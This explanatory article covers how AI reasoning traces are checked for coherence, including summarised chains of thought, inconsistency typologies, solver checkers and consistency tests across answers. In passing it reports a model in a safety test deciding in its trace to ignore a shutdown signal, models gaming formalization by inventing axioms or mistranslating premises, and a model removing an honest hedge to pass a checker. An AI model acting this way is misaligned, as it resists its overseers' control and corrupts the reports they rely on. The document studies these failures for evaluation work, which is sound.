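# Automated and human assessment of coherence in AI reasoning

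## What coherence in a reasoning trace is, and the ways it fails

Many large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write out reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. A model may use it to restate the question, try an approach, do calculations, revise earlier steps and reach a conclusion. People who test models for safety read traces as evidence of how a model made a decision. Doing so assumes that the trace is coherent and related to the answer.

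Coherence is how well the parts of a reasoning trace and its answer fit together and support one another, and it is a matter of degree. A model can contradict itself halfway through, drop a consideration it has just called decisive, or give an answer its reasoning does not support. Evaluators look for such failures by using logic programs, comparing a model's answers with one another, using other language models as judges, and reading the traces. All of these methods depend on what text the evaluator has.

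### Raw reasoning, a summary, or nothing

Users of earlier models got a chain of thought by asking for one, typically with the words "think step by step". Newer reasoning models learn to produce one through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that this training teaches models to generate a chain of thought before answering, and in effect searches for the chains that best help the model reach a high-reward answer. It therefore selects chains that are useful to the model, which may not be clear to a reader.

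Outsiders rarely see the raw chain of thought. No setting in Anthropic's programming interface returns it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a customer can request a summary written by a different model or accept an empty field, the default on Claude Opus 5.5 and the company's other recent models. A customer who asks the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may get a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide to GPT-5.5 and its siblings, customers get at most a summary, and only if they ask. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries that the customer must switch on, and its *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese guide with sample code for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, warns that a summary may be empty or missing. According to SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, the company exposes summaries of Grok 4.7's reasoning and encrypts the reasoning itself.

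DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, instead provides the chain of thought in a separate field next to the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode* documentation. Anyone who runs OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models can also read the raw text, though OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules out the same access for the company's hosted models "for the time being". Selected evaluators get more access than customers. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, reports in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it raw chains of thought from their most capable internal models.

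These differences matter for checking coherence. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas of the reasoning, but a summary can do that and still omit steps. Coherence often depends on small words or phrases such as "unless" or "no, that was wrong". A summariser can make a sound trace look contradictory by dropping the sentence in which the model withdrew a claim, or hide a real contradiction by tidying up the reasoning.

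Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, encountered every variety while collecting transcripts for one study. GPT-5.4 returned no reasoning, because its default reasoning effort was "none" and even a summary had to be specially requested. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned summaries, often a few short sentences describing what the model was doing at each stage. DeepSeek V4 Pro returned extended reasoning, some of it gibberish. Santano dropped GPT-5.4 and compared the others, so part of any difference between Gemini and DeepSeek may come from the kind of text each company supplies.

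### Five properties that are easy to run together

Suppose someone asks a model whether to visit a museum today or tomorrow, and the model writes:

> The museum closes at five. It is half past three and the train takes an hour. That leaves half an hour at most, which is too short. It would be better to go tomorrow.

Consistency is the absence of contradiction. This trace is consistent, but it would not be if a later line relied on the museum closing at six.

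Coherence requires more than consistency, because statements can all be true and still be unrelated. If we replace the sentence about the time and the journey with "The train is blue" and remove the half hour, nothing in the trace contradicts anything else, but the closing time no longer has any bearing on the advice. Consistency is one part of coherence, and an isolated inconsistency in a long trace lowers its coherence without destroying it.

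An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is valid to infer from the time, the journey and the closing hour that a visitor who sets out now cannot have more than half an hour inside. The next step, to "go tomorrow", is not valid, because a person who wants to see a single painting could accept every premise and still go today. Practical reasoning is full of steps like this, and they can still be good reasons. Valid reasoning can also be inconsistent, because in classical logic contradictory premises entail every conclusion. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) apply "validity" to whole traces and use it to mean logical soundness. In that usage, a valid trace is always coherent, but a coherent trace need not be valid.

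Correctness concerns only the answer. If tomorrow is Monday and the museum shuts on Mondays, "go tomorrow" is wrong, but the trace is no less coherent. A correct answer can also come with an incoherent trace. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both solved 63.6% of the problems in MATH500, a set of mathematics questions. Their scores for the quality of reasoning in their most confident traces differed by 16.5 points out of 100. Another model in the study, Phi-4-Reasoning, often surrounded a correct answer with degenerate text.

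A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. Suppose the user had also mentioned feeling tired, and this remark, not the timetable, led the model to answer "tomorrow". The trace would read the same, so it would be coherent but unfaithful, and rereading it would not reveal the problem. An experimenter could test for this by deleting the remark, keeping the timetable the same, and asking again to see whether the advice changes. Some of OpenAI's tests work similarly. Researchers change something in a model's situation and check whether a monitor that reads the chain of thought can tell why the behaviour changed.

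Santano points out that an evaluator can check the fit between reasoning and answer on existing transcripts, whereas testing faithfulness requires new runs under controlled changes. Santano therefore treats passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a trace as evidence. A muddled trace may still be faithful if it accurately records a muddled computation.

The literature has no settled vocabulary, so two studies that report a score under the same name may have measured different things. Pathak and colleagues use a scoring rubric in which "faithfulness" means internal consistency without hidden shortcuts, and "coherence" means logical flow between steps. Santano uses "consistency" for the whole relation between reasoning and answer, which is closer to coherence than to the mere absence of contradiction.

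### Local and global coherence

Local coherence holds between a step and its neighbours, and global coherence holds between the whole trace and the answer. A worked example in Samineni and colleagues shows a trace that is locally but not globally coherent. A survey of 200 students finds that 40% like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both, and the question is how many like at least one. The model computes 80 basketball fans and 60 chess fans, then adds them to get 140. Each line follows from the one before, but the trace never uses the 20%, so it counts 40 students twice. The correct answer is 80 + 60 − 40 = 100. Someone who reads two lines at a time could easily miss the error, because it comes from information the trace leaves out.

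In a second, contrasting example from the same paper, Bob paid $6,000 for his acorns, Alice paid nine times as much for 3,600 acorns, and the question is what she paid for each. The model writes that Alice paid $54,000 in total and then, without showing the division, that the price was $15 per acorn. This correctly answers the question asked, but Samineni and colleagues count the missing division as an error.

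Their measure of coherence is the absence of such errors in the steps, so it mostly measures local coherence. They report that training can improve it without making solutions valid or correct. Global faults are harder to reduce to a list of step errors. For example, a trace on which of two phone plans is cheaper might move from call charges to coverage, then to travel, and then to a recommendation without ever returning to price, even though every sentence fits the one before.

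### Santano's six kinds of inconsistency

Santano's paper, published in July 2026, is an attempt to sort global faults, along with some local ones, into types. It concerns transcripts from AI safety evaluations, where a question often has no single right answer and a check on correctness is therefore no help. Santano's test for consistency is whether a reader can trace a path from what the reasoning settled on, or was heading towards, to what the answer does. There are six ways to fall short, and an evaluator tests for them in a fixed order and stops at the first that applies:

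1. The answer is missing or empty. The transcript gets the label "not applicable".
2. Absent reasoning: the text restates the question or offers a generic preamble, and never engages with the matter.
3. Contradictory reasoning: before any answer, the trace argues in explicitly incompatible directions.
4. Apparent confusion: the trace is diffuse and builds towards no conclusion, without openly opposing itself.
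5. Reasoning reversal: the final conclusion of the trace clearly points one way and the answer commits to another.
6. Reasoning abandonment: the trace raises specific considerations that the answer ignores.
7. Perfunctory reasoning: there is some reasoning, but too little to have plausibly produced so specific an answer.
8. None of these applies. The transcript is consistent.

A reader can detect absent, contradictory or confused reasoning from the trace alone, but has to compare the trace with the answer to detect reversal, abandonment or perfunctory reasoning. In one of Santano's examples, a model playing a warehouse robot receives a shutdown signal and decides in its trace to ignore it and keep sorting. Santano then rewrote the answer so that the robot accepts the shutdown, which created a clear reversal. An unaltered transcript contains a possible case of abandonment. Asked whether to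 speed up drilling at a site where that would probably kill any organisms, gpt-oss-120b decided in its trace to decline to make a recommendation but to offer general comments on ethics and planetary protection guidelines. The answer contained only a refusal. A lenient reader could still consider it consistent with the trace, which also included the words "We'll do a brief refusal".

The tests are applied in order to keep an evaluator from choosing a familiar label, especially reversal, when another fits better. The order affects how many transcripts are counted under each kind of inconsistency, but not the total number of inconsistent transcripts. For example, a trace that argues both ways and is followed by an answer that goes against its last stated conclusion is counted as contradictory, not as a reversal.

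Some labels are still hard to tell apart even when they are considered in order. Santano illustrates perfunctory reasoning with a one-sentence trace in which the model says that it is an AI assistant organising a conference on sustainable agriculture. The answer that follows is a detailed plan in eight parts. But the trace only restates the task, which is the mark of absent reasoning. Since "absent" comes earlier in the list, it should arguably be the label here.

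A more serious gap is that the "not applicable" option covers a missing answer but not a missing trace. When Santano had a language model apply the scheme, it assigned "absent reasoning", with high confidence, to a DeepSeek transcript that contained no reasoning. In such cases, the model under evaluation may have skipped its reasoning, its reasoning may have been switched off, or the reasoning may not have been saved. Several providers now return an empty reasoning field by default, so an evaluator who does not separate these cases would mistake a display setting for a fault in the model. Summaries omit detail by design, which raises a similar worry about perfunctory reasoning, the most common fault found in Gemini 3.1 Pro on one of the tasks.

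### Why hedging and exploring do not count

Santano does not count uncertainty, hedging or weighing several directions as faults, since a trace is for working through a problem. Anthropic describes its models as trying approaches in their thinking, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that do not hold up. A trace written this way will contain "it must be A" and, later, "so it cannot be A". These sentences conflict, but the model has withdrawn the first by the time it writes the second. A contradiction is a fault only when the model still maintains both claims. A supposition such as "Suppose the train is late" is not a claim, and a hedge such as "B is probably better, though the data are poor" is compatible with answering B.

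A checker that flags every pair of opposed sentences would therefore penalise models for correcting themselves. Santano similarly accepts a single letter as a consistent answer to a multiple-choice question, however long the deliberation, as long as the letter follows from where the deliberation ended.

It can be difficult to tell where the reasoning ended. In one of Santano's transcripts, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to say which stage of a model's development a fragment of build-system code would come from. The reasoning leaned towards pretraining, the first bulk stage of training on text, until the last paragraph, where the model reconsidered because the wording of the question "points towards an evaluation context". Its answer was still pretraining. The judging model called this a reversal, again with high confidence, which is the natural reading of the visible text. But that text was a summary.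 If the full trace went on for three more lines and came back to pretraining, the model had explored an alternative and rejected it, and the summariser created the apparent reversal by leaving those lines out.

### A trace to work with: two clinics

The following trace is invented. A model has to advise a donor who can fund one of two clinics.

> Clinic A serves 400 patients for $80,000, or $200 per patient. Clinic B serves 250 patients for $75,000, or $250 per patient. B's patients have no other clinic within 50 km, which matters greatly. Cost per patient should decide. So we should fund B.

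It contains one mistake. Dividing $75,000 by 250 gives $300, so the three figures for clinic B cannot all be true. This is an inconsistency in the strict sense, and a local one. It doesn't change the ranking on cost alone, since A is cheaper at either figure. Santano's scheme would probably miss it, because the evaluator looks for arguments that support incompatible conclusions and doesn't check factual accuracy.

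The last three sentences are harder to judge. If "cost per patient should decide" means that cost overrides everything else, the reasoning supports A and the answer reverses it. If remoteness matters so much that cost should decide only between clinics equally within reach of their patients, B follows well enough, and the only flaw is that the trace doesn't say so. A third reader might think the trace gives two deciding considerations without reconciling them. Under Santano's order, that reader stops at "contradictory reasoning" and does not check for reversal. Whether remoteness affected the model's answer is a question of faithfulness, which readers can't determine from the text. An experimenter could test it by changing the prompt to put another clinic 5 km from B's patients and asking again.

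The choice between the clinics depends on the weight given to remoteness. Suppose one remote patient counts for as much as *w* patients who have other clinics nearby. Clinic A then delivers one unit of benefit per $200 and clinic B delivers *w* units per $300, so B is better value when *w* is above 1.5. With the mistaken figure of $250, the threshold drops to 1.25. A reader who sets *w* at 1.4 would accept "fund B" on the figures as written and reject it on the correct ones, so the slip that looked harmless on plain cost can change the verdict once remoteness counts. The trace gives no value for *w*. The word "greatly" suggests that it is well above 1, but readers have to choose the number themselves.

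## Checking a trace with logic solvers

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of formal statements can all be true together. It can detect the error in clinic B's figures using only logic and arithmetic. For example, the solver reports a contradiction if an evaluator enters "B has 250 patients", "B costs $75,000", "B costs $250 per patient" and "total cost is cost per patient times number of patients".

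The same consistency test shows whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The solver checks whether the premises and the negation of the conclusion can all be true together. If they can't, the inference is valid. With exact rules, the solver gives the same answer every time.

A solver can't read English, so someone has to translate each sentence into a logical formula, which is called formalisation, and add any premises the trace leaves out. The clinic trace never states that total cost is cost per patient times number of patients, and without that formula the solver finds no contradiction among the other three. In the systems below, language models do both jobs.

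### VeriCoT, one step at a time

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a checker that works through a trace in order and keeps a growing list of statements it has accepted. It uses Z3, a widely used solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic. For each step of the trace, VeriCoT does the following:

1. **Formalise the step.** A language model translates it into a formula, reusing the names in earlier formulas and declaring new ones where it needs them. If repeated attempts fail, the label is "untranslatable" and VeriCoT moves on.
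2. **Test for contradiction.** If the accepted statements rule the formula out, the label is "contradiction".
3. **Test for entailment.** If the accepted statements imply the formula, the step passes and joins the list.
4. **Generate missing premises.** If the formula is neither ruled out nor implied, a language model proposes premises that would support it, taken from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them and discards any that conflict with the list.
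5. **Vet the premises.** This stage is optional. A model judge checks whether the source text supports a premise, or whether a common-sense premise is acceptable.
6. **Test for entailment again.** If the formula now follows, the step passes. If it still doesn't, the label is "ungrounded".

A trace counts as valid only if every step passes. VeriCoT also returns the premises it used, so a reader can see what they would have to believe to accept the reasoning. The solver does not check whether those premises are true. Feng and colleagues point out that the list might include "the sky is purple", which is why they added the judge.

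### How old is Charlie?

Feng and colleagues work through an example in which Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The question is whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023, and a document says that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent.

The first step of the trace restates Charlie's birth year and household, which the question supports directly. The second says that he is at most 18 in 2023, or `age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18`. Nothing on the list mentions ages yet, so the model supplies a common-sense premise, that someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year:

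`for all x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)`

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows. The third step, that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies, follows from the document's more generous rule. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then follows without further premises.

Feng and colleagues add that if the second step had wrongly contained "at most 15", VeriCoT would report an inconsistency, because the premise about ages contradicts it. But the formulas they print don't contradict it, because they set a maximum of 18 on Charlie's age and no minimum. If Charlie were 12, all of them would be true, and so would `age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 15`. The claim is therefore unsupported, not contradicted, and the right label is "ungrounded".

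The solver can find a contradiction only if the list also includes a lower limit, such as `age(x, y) ≥ y − birthYear(x) − 1`, which makes Charlie at least 17. That limit must already be in the list when VeriCoT reaches the step, because VeriCoT tests for contradiction before it looks for new premises. A person sees the conflict at once because they know how birthdays work, but the solver can use only what is in the list.

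Either label rejects the step, but the two call for different repairs, one for a false claim and the other for a claim that lacks support. Anyone who counts contradictions to measure consistency will also get a number that depends on how a language model worded a truism about ages.

Something similar happens in VeriCoT's actual output. One trace, about a puzzle with invented facts about animals, includes the claims that the mouse eats the tiger and that "no other eating relationships exist". The second claim is false because the rabbit also eats the dog in the puzzle. VeriCoT labelled it "ungrounded" because its premises did not include the fact about the rabbit.

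### What the validation rates measure

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a model from 2024, on three datasets. ProofWriter contains small sets of invented facts and rules, like those in the animal puzzle. BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA contains questions about US tax law. The last column below is calculated from the other three and is not in their paper.

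| Dataset | Traces validated | Validated traces with a correct answer ("precision") | All traces with a correct answer | Rejected traces with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

"Precision" here means the share of validated traces whose final answer is correct, whereas it usually means the share of flagged cases that are real faults. Feng and colleagues did not ask human readers whether the validated traces were sound or the rejected ones faulty, so these figures don't show how often VeriCoT's verdicts match a careful reader's judgment of the reasoning.

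VeriCoT's verdict predicts correct answers much better on ProofWriter than on the other datasets. On ProofWriter, validated traces are far more likely than rejected ones to end in the right answer. On BioASQ, 84% of validated traces do, compared with 80% of rejected ones. VeriCoT validated traces for about 86 of the 340 BioASQ test questions, and these contain only two or three more correct answers than 86 traces picked at random would.

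Most rejections were for ungrounded steps. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that models assume too much, but ordinary prose also leaves much for the reader to fill in. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning with Z3, found that the solver was similarly strict. It labelled a substantial share of cases neutral for lack of information, and was more conservative than language models classifying the same material.

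VeriCoT's labels can also help a model correct itself. When Feng and colleagues showed the model its errors and asked for a revision, the share of validated traces rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy changed little, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA. The revised traces were easier to validate, which is useful to someone who wants to audit them, but the model's answers were mostly no better.

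### Checking while the model writes

VeriCoT has to infer the unstated assumptions in a finished trace, whereas *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model to state them as it reasons. Each step must list its context (the given premises and earlier conclusions it uses), an explanation (background knowledge such as "a father is a parent") and a conclusion. The prompt tells the model to use explanations only to connect related meanings, never to fill logical gaps. A second model formalises all three parts, and Z3 checks whether the conclusion follows from the context and explanation.

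LogicTrack checks each step of a trace as the model generates it. It scores the step by combining the solver's result with a judge's assessment of whether the premises are grounded. If the score is too low, the model has to rewrite the step before continuing. After two failed retries, LogicTrack keeps the highest-scoring candidate, so a completed trace may still contain steps that failed the check.

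Hu and colleagues tried this on seven models and eight benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini, the average share of unverified steps fell from 37.3% to 19.0%, and accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. The share of problems with a correct answer and every step verified rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. Accuracy rose less for the other models, by about 0.2 to 4.3 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worse on some measures, and its share of unverified steps on the SARA benchmark rose from 55.0% to 68.4%.

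LogicTrack's gains in verification need careful interpretation, because it rewrites steps until they pass a solver check and the score then counts steps that pass solver checks. Accuracy is a more independent measure, and it doesn't always improve when verification does. On LogiQA, a set of reading-comprehension problems, GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps fell from 46.3% to 16.1%, but its accuracy also fell, from 61.9% to 54.6%. In another test, with Llama-3.1-8B on SARA, Hu and colleagues switched off the solver's part of the score and kept only the judge's. Nearly half the steps went unverified, yet accuracy was slightly higher than with the full system.

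Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, train a model to write each step twice, once in English and once as a Z3 formula. They use the solver's verdicts as training rewards and reward a step for being novel, meaning that it follows from the problem but not from the earlier steps alone. This catches traces that keep restating the same fact, which tests for contradiction and entailment miss because every step is consistent and valid.

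The last test is meant to check whether the steps fit the final answer, which is the part of coherence that matters most to someone reading a trace as evidence. It checks only whether the steps and the answer can be true together, so a trace about the colour of the train would pass with any advice about museums. The solver also checks only the formula in each step, so the English beside it could say something else.

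### When the translation is wrong

All of these systems depend on how accurately the formulas represent the trace. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) notes that a solver checks only the input it receives. If the translating model omits a premise, reverses an inference or encodes a different problem, the solver can return a correct verdict on something other than the original reasoning.

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates bad translations that don't run, which are easy to spot, from those that run but encode the wrong meaning, which are the harder problem. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives small examples of the second kind: a model might write "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which a solver treats as unrelated, drop the "for all" from a rule, or invent a premise. In a hand check of 108 formalised proof steps, *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*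 (2026) found that the model sometimes left out a condition set earlier in the proof.

English can also be ambiguous. "Some nurse treats every patient" can mean that one nurse treats them all or that each patient has a nurse. The two readings translate into different formulas, and only the first supports the conclusion that a single nurse is overworked. *FOL-Proof* (2026) found sentences of this form that were certified under the second reading when the reference translation used the first.

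In the same study, models produced 3,000 translations on LongFaithCheck, the hardest dataset. Of these, 1,288 (43%) were malformed, 23.1% matched the reference, and roughly a third were readable by a solver but differed from the reference. On three simpler datasets, between 66.1% and 73.6% matched. Having a model check the translation did not help much. Two model judges accepted nearly all the correct translations on LongFaithCheck but rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of the incorrect ones.

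A model might also distort the translation to make a proof work. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested this with problems in English and proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. When one model translated and proved in a single pass, gaming was rare, even under conditions designed to bring it out. When the two stages were separate, GPT-5 made up axioms at the proving stage, which comparing the two stages can reveal. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises at the first stage, and a model judge did not detect it.

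*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell translation errors from reasoning errors by translating each trace twice into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. The first translation follows the trace closely, while the second starts by restating each step in stricter terms to bring out hidden assumptions. An auditing stage then compares the facts, constraints and goals of the two programs. If they diverge, or if an apparent violation disappears after a harmless rewrite such as renaming a variable, SymDiag treats the problem as a translation error and tries again. Otherwise it treats the problem as a reasoning error and reports the failing step with evidence such as a counterexample. A trace passes if all its steps pass in at least one approved translation.

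Before any auditing, 46.6% of cases failed. Translation errors accounted for 20.1 percentage points of that and program crashes for another 5.5, so more than half of the failures were unrelated to the reasoning. After several rounds of auditing, the pass rate was 81.4%, up from 53.4%.

Unlike VeriCoT, SymDiag has been compared with labels that people checked. Cui and colleagues audited 240 traces by hand, 30 from each of eight datasets in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. On these traces, SymDiag had an F1 score of 70.7 out of 100. F1 is an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. SymDiag scored higher on every dataset than a model judge built on the same language model.

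Cui and colleagues label a trace "faithful" if its answer is correct and no one can locate a defect in it, and "unfaithful" otherwise. These labels don't quite measure coherence, because every trace with a wrong answer counts as faulty, even one that reasons correctly from a false premise. A detector can therefore improve its score by detecting wrong answers. The labels also don't measure whether a trace is faithful to the process behind the answer. In addition, because the same model writes both translations, it can misinterpret a sentence the same way in both.

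Some sentences can't be translated into logic. One SARA trace included a remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications" because an employer was American. VeriCoT marked the remark as untranslatable because its logic cannot express possibility. After receiving this error, the model deleted the remark and the trace passed. The feedback led the model to remove a legitimate hedge, so the revised trace sounds more certain than the original.

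### Premises that rescue a bad argument

Most of VeriCoT's validated traces depend on premise generation. When Feng and colleagues switched that stage off, the share of traces validated fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Much of the added material is harmless, such as facts copied from the question. But the model that proposes premises is given the conclusion they must support, and any argument can be made valid by adding the right premise, which at worst just states that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion.

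The tax trace with the deleted hedge comes close to this. Its third step is the claim that a section of the statute covers all agricultural labour, but the source text says only that the section "applies to agricultural labor". VeriCoT added, as common sense, the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour. The solver then confirmed that the third step follows from this premise, which is practically the same claim. A lawyer would want to know whether the section has exceptions, which common sense can hardly settle.

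A premise added by the checker can also create a fault. A BioASQ question asks whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The trace contains the statement that they let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and the conclusion that they are permeable to therapeutic macromolecules. VeriCoT added the premise that any such macromolecule weighs more than 1,000 daltons, and reported a contradiction. Feng and colleagues present this as a subtle flaw that their system caught, and it may well be one, but the contradiction rests partly on the premise that VeriCoT added.

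The model's revised trace argues that one type of hemichannel, Cx43, lets macromolecules through, and Feng and colleagues report that this trace passed the solver's check. In the printed formulas, macromolecules still weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and nothing heavier than 1,000 daltons can get through a hemichannel. But every macromolecule can get through a Cx43 channel, every Cx43 channel is a hemichannel, and at least one Cx43 channel exists. These formulas can all be true only if there are no macromolecules, which the solver allows because no formula requires any to exist. The conflict that made the first version fail is therefore still present in the second.

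A related problem is that anything follows from inconsistent premises. To guard against this, Ali and colleagues count an inference only if its premises and conclusion are jointly satisfiable. That check would not catch the missing macromolecules, because the formulas are consistent. Catching them would require also checking that each class the trace mentions can have members.

VeriCoT relies on a model judge to catch bad premises. The judge found 83.9% of the common-sense premises acceptable on SARA, 90.5% on ProofWriter and 93.0% on BioASQ, and found between 77% and 81% of them necessary for the step they supported. These figures depend on how reliable the judge is, since it is itself a language model. In LogicTrack, GPT-4o-mini both writes the formulas and judges the premises, with instructions to be lenient and flag only direct and unambiguous conflicts.

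Some leniency is justified, because a checker that adds no premises rejects almost every trace that people would find reasonable, as the figures without premise generation show. But if it adds whatever premises a trace needs, it accepts almost anything. Which premises it should add depends on what an informed reader would take for granted, which logic alone doesn't determine.

### What a solver can't decide, or can't decide in time

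Even with a perfect translation, a solver may not give an answer. These systems use first-order logic, which has "for all" and "there exists" as well as "and", "or" and "not". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every argument in first-order logic, whether it is valid. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows, but may never end if it doesn't. An observer therefore can't always tell whether a search that is still running will find a proof.

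Many restricted forms of logic are decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches an answer. Z3 easily handles claims about named individuals with simple sums and inequalities, like the clinic figures. The guarantee of an answer can lapse with general rules, which the examples of Charlie's age and the tax statute both need. Z3 may then return "unknown" or run out of time.

VeriCoT's published procedure has no label for a step that the solver can't decide. Such a step would presumably end up as "ungrounded", since the solver can't show that it follows. LogicTrack gives an undecided step partial credit because it may be too hard for the solver rather than wrong. But Hu and colleagues describe no separate score for a step that the solver finds consistent with its premises but unsupported by them, so a plain non sequitur may get the same partial credit.

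The amount of computation is a problem even where the logic is decidable. Checking statements two at a time is fast but misses conflicts that only appear among three or more. For clinic B, any two of "250 patients", "$75,000" and "$250 per patient" can be true together, but all three can't, given the rule that links them. A trace with 40 statements has 780 pairs but about a trillion subsets.

A solver can check all 40 statements at once, which avoids listing the subsets, but the joint problem is also hard. If the statements involve 40 independent yes-or-no facts, there are again about a trillion combinations of answers. Good solvers rule out most combinations without checking each one, and everyday problems are often easy. Still, no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the statements are inconsistent, the evaluator also wants to know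 which ones clash. Solvers can return a conflicting subset, which Cui and colleagues use as evidence, though it may not be the smallest one.

LogicTrack saves time by checking each step only against the context that step lists, so if step nine contradicts step two without citing it, the solver never compares them. VeriCoT compares each step with everything accepted so far, so the list it has to check against keeps growing. Each step can also take several calls to a language model for translation, premises and judging.

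*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao et al., 2026) reduces the computation needed for checking by restricting what a model can claim. Its main test is grid puzzles, in which a few people each have a different pet, job and so on. The model makes one claim at a time, such as that Alice has the cat. A small program keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities, crosses out what the claim excludes, and rejects the claim if that leaves someone with no possible pet. For *n* people and *k* attributes, the work per claim grows no faster than *n*²*k*, which is negligible compared with running the model.

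Usmanova and colleagues give the example of a trace in which the model works out that Adam is the engineer but lists him as the teacher in the final answer. The program would reject the second claim immediately. But it tests only for consistency, and they acknowledge that a fabricated claim can get through if it fits what came before. On 14 puzzles, Claude Haiku solved none with an ordinary chain of thought and 12 with the checks. It solved all 14 when the program also gave hints about which cell to work on next. In a further experiment, hints alone were enough to solve every puzzle, while checks alone were enough for 72%. The model's main difficulty was choosing the next cell, which testing for contradictions does not address.

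### The clinic trace as a strict rule and as a default

Funding advice isn't laid out in a grid like a logic puzzle. The clinic trace contains the argument "Cost per patient should decide. So we should fund B", and to check it, an evaluator has to choose one reading of the first sentence.

The wrong figure has to go first, because while it stands the solver will confirm "fund A" and "fund B" alike. Suppose the evaluator corrects B's cost to $300 per patient and keeps A's at $200. Read strictly, the sentence about cost becomes:

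`for all x, y: if cost(x) < cost(y), then not fund(y)`

A costs less than B, so the rule forbids funding B, but the answer is to fund B. Z3 finds that these statements can't all be true, so the verdict is "contradiction".

On the looser reading, cost settles the matter unless something special gets in the way. That makes it a default:

`for all x, y: if cost(x) < cost(y) and not exception(y), then not fund(y)`

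Now the contradiction is gone. Z3 can make all the formulas true by treating clinic B as an exception, which the formulas neither imply nor rule out. The answer is still unsupported, because the rule no longer forbids funding B but gives no reason to fund it. VeriCoT would then look for a premise that supports the answer, and could easily find one: "If a clinic's patients have no other clinic within 50 km, fund it even if it costs more." The trace passes with that premise added, but the premise assumes that remoteness outweighs cost, which a critic of the advice would dispute.

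The result also depends on the solver. In Prolog, the usual way to write "not exception(y)" treats anything the program can't prove as false. If no rule says that remote clinics are exceptions, Prolog infers that B isn't one, and the default forbids funding it. The contradiction then returns, even though Z3 found none with the same default.

SymDiag's two translations might disagree over this sentence, with one treating it as a strict rule and the other as a default. Its auditor would attribute the disagreement to translation, but both translations are reasonable. The fault, if there is one, is that the trace leaves unclear how far cost should determine the decision.

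## Comparing a model's answers with one another

An evaluator can check a model's coherence without translating or even reading its trace, by asking it several related questions and checking whether the answers can all be true. If a model answers yes to both "Should the donor fund clinic A rather than clinic B?" and "Should the donor fund clinic B rather than clinic A?", at least one answer is wrong, however good the reasoning behind each looks. The evaluator doesn't need to know which clinic is better, so such tests are useful for questions that no one can yet answer, such as forecasts.

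### Questions whose answers constrain each other

Some tests need only yes-or-no answers. Others use probabilities, which must obey these axioms: no probability is below 0, a certain event has probability 1, and if two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies ten tests to language models, including all but the last of those below. The weather questions are invented.

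| Test | Questions | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will it rain? Will it stay dry? | The probabilities add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | Will it rain? Will there be rainfall? | The probabilities are equal |
| Consequence | Will over 10 mm of rain fall? Will any rain fall? | Heavy rain is no more probable than rain |
| And/or | Rain? Wind? Both? At least one? | P(rain) + P(wind) = P(both) + P(at least one) |
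| Conditional | Rain? A flood, if it rains? Rain and a flood? | P(rain) × P(flood if rain) = P(rain and flood) |
| Transitivity | Did A come before B? B before C? A before C? | Yes to the first two requires yes to the third |

### A pair of bets that loses either way

Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. If these are its fair prices, it should accept a price of $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.10 together and exactly one will pay out, so the model loses $0.10 whatever the weather. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, a bettor could make a sure profit by buying both tickets from the model.

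Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. It proves that the two numbers can't both be right, because no single assignment of probabilities contains them both. It doesn't show which one is wrong, since the best estimate for rain might be 0.6, 0.5 or something else. The model also might not accept the bets. A cautious person might turn down a bet at a price they consider fair, and a model that gave the two numbers in separate conversations could not compare them.

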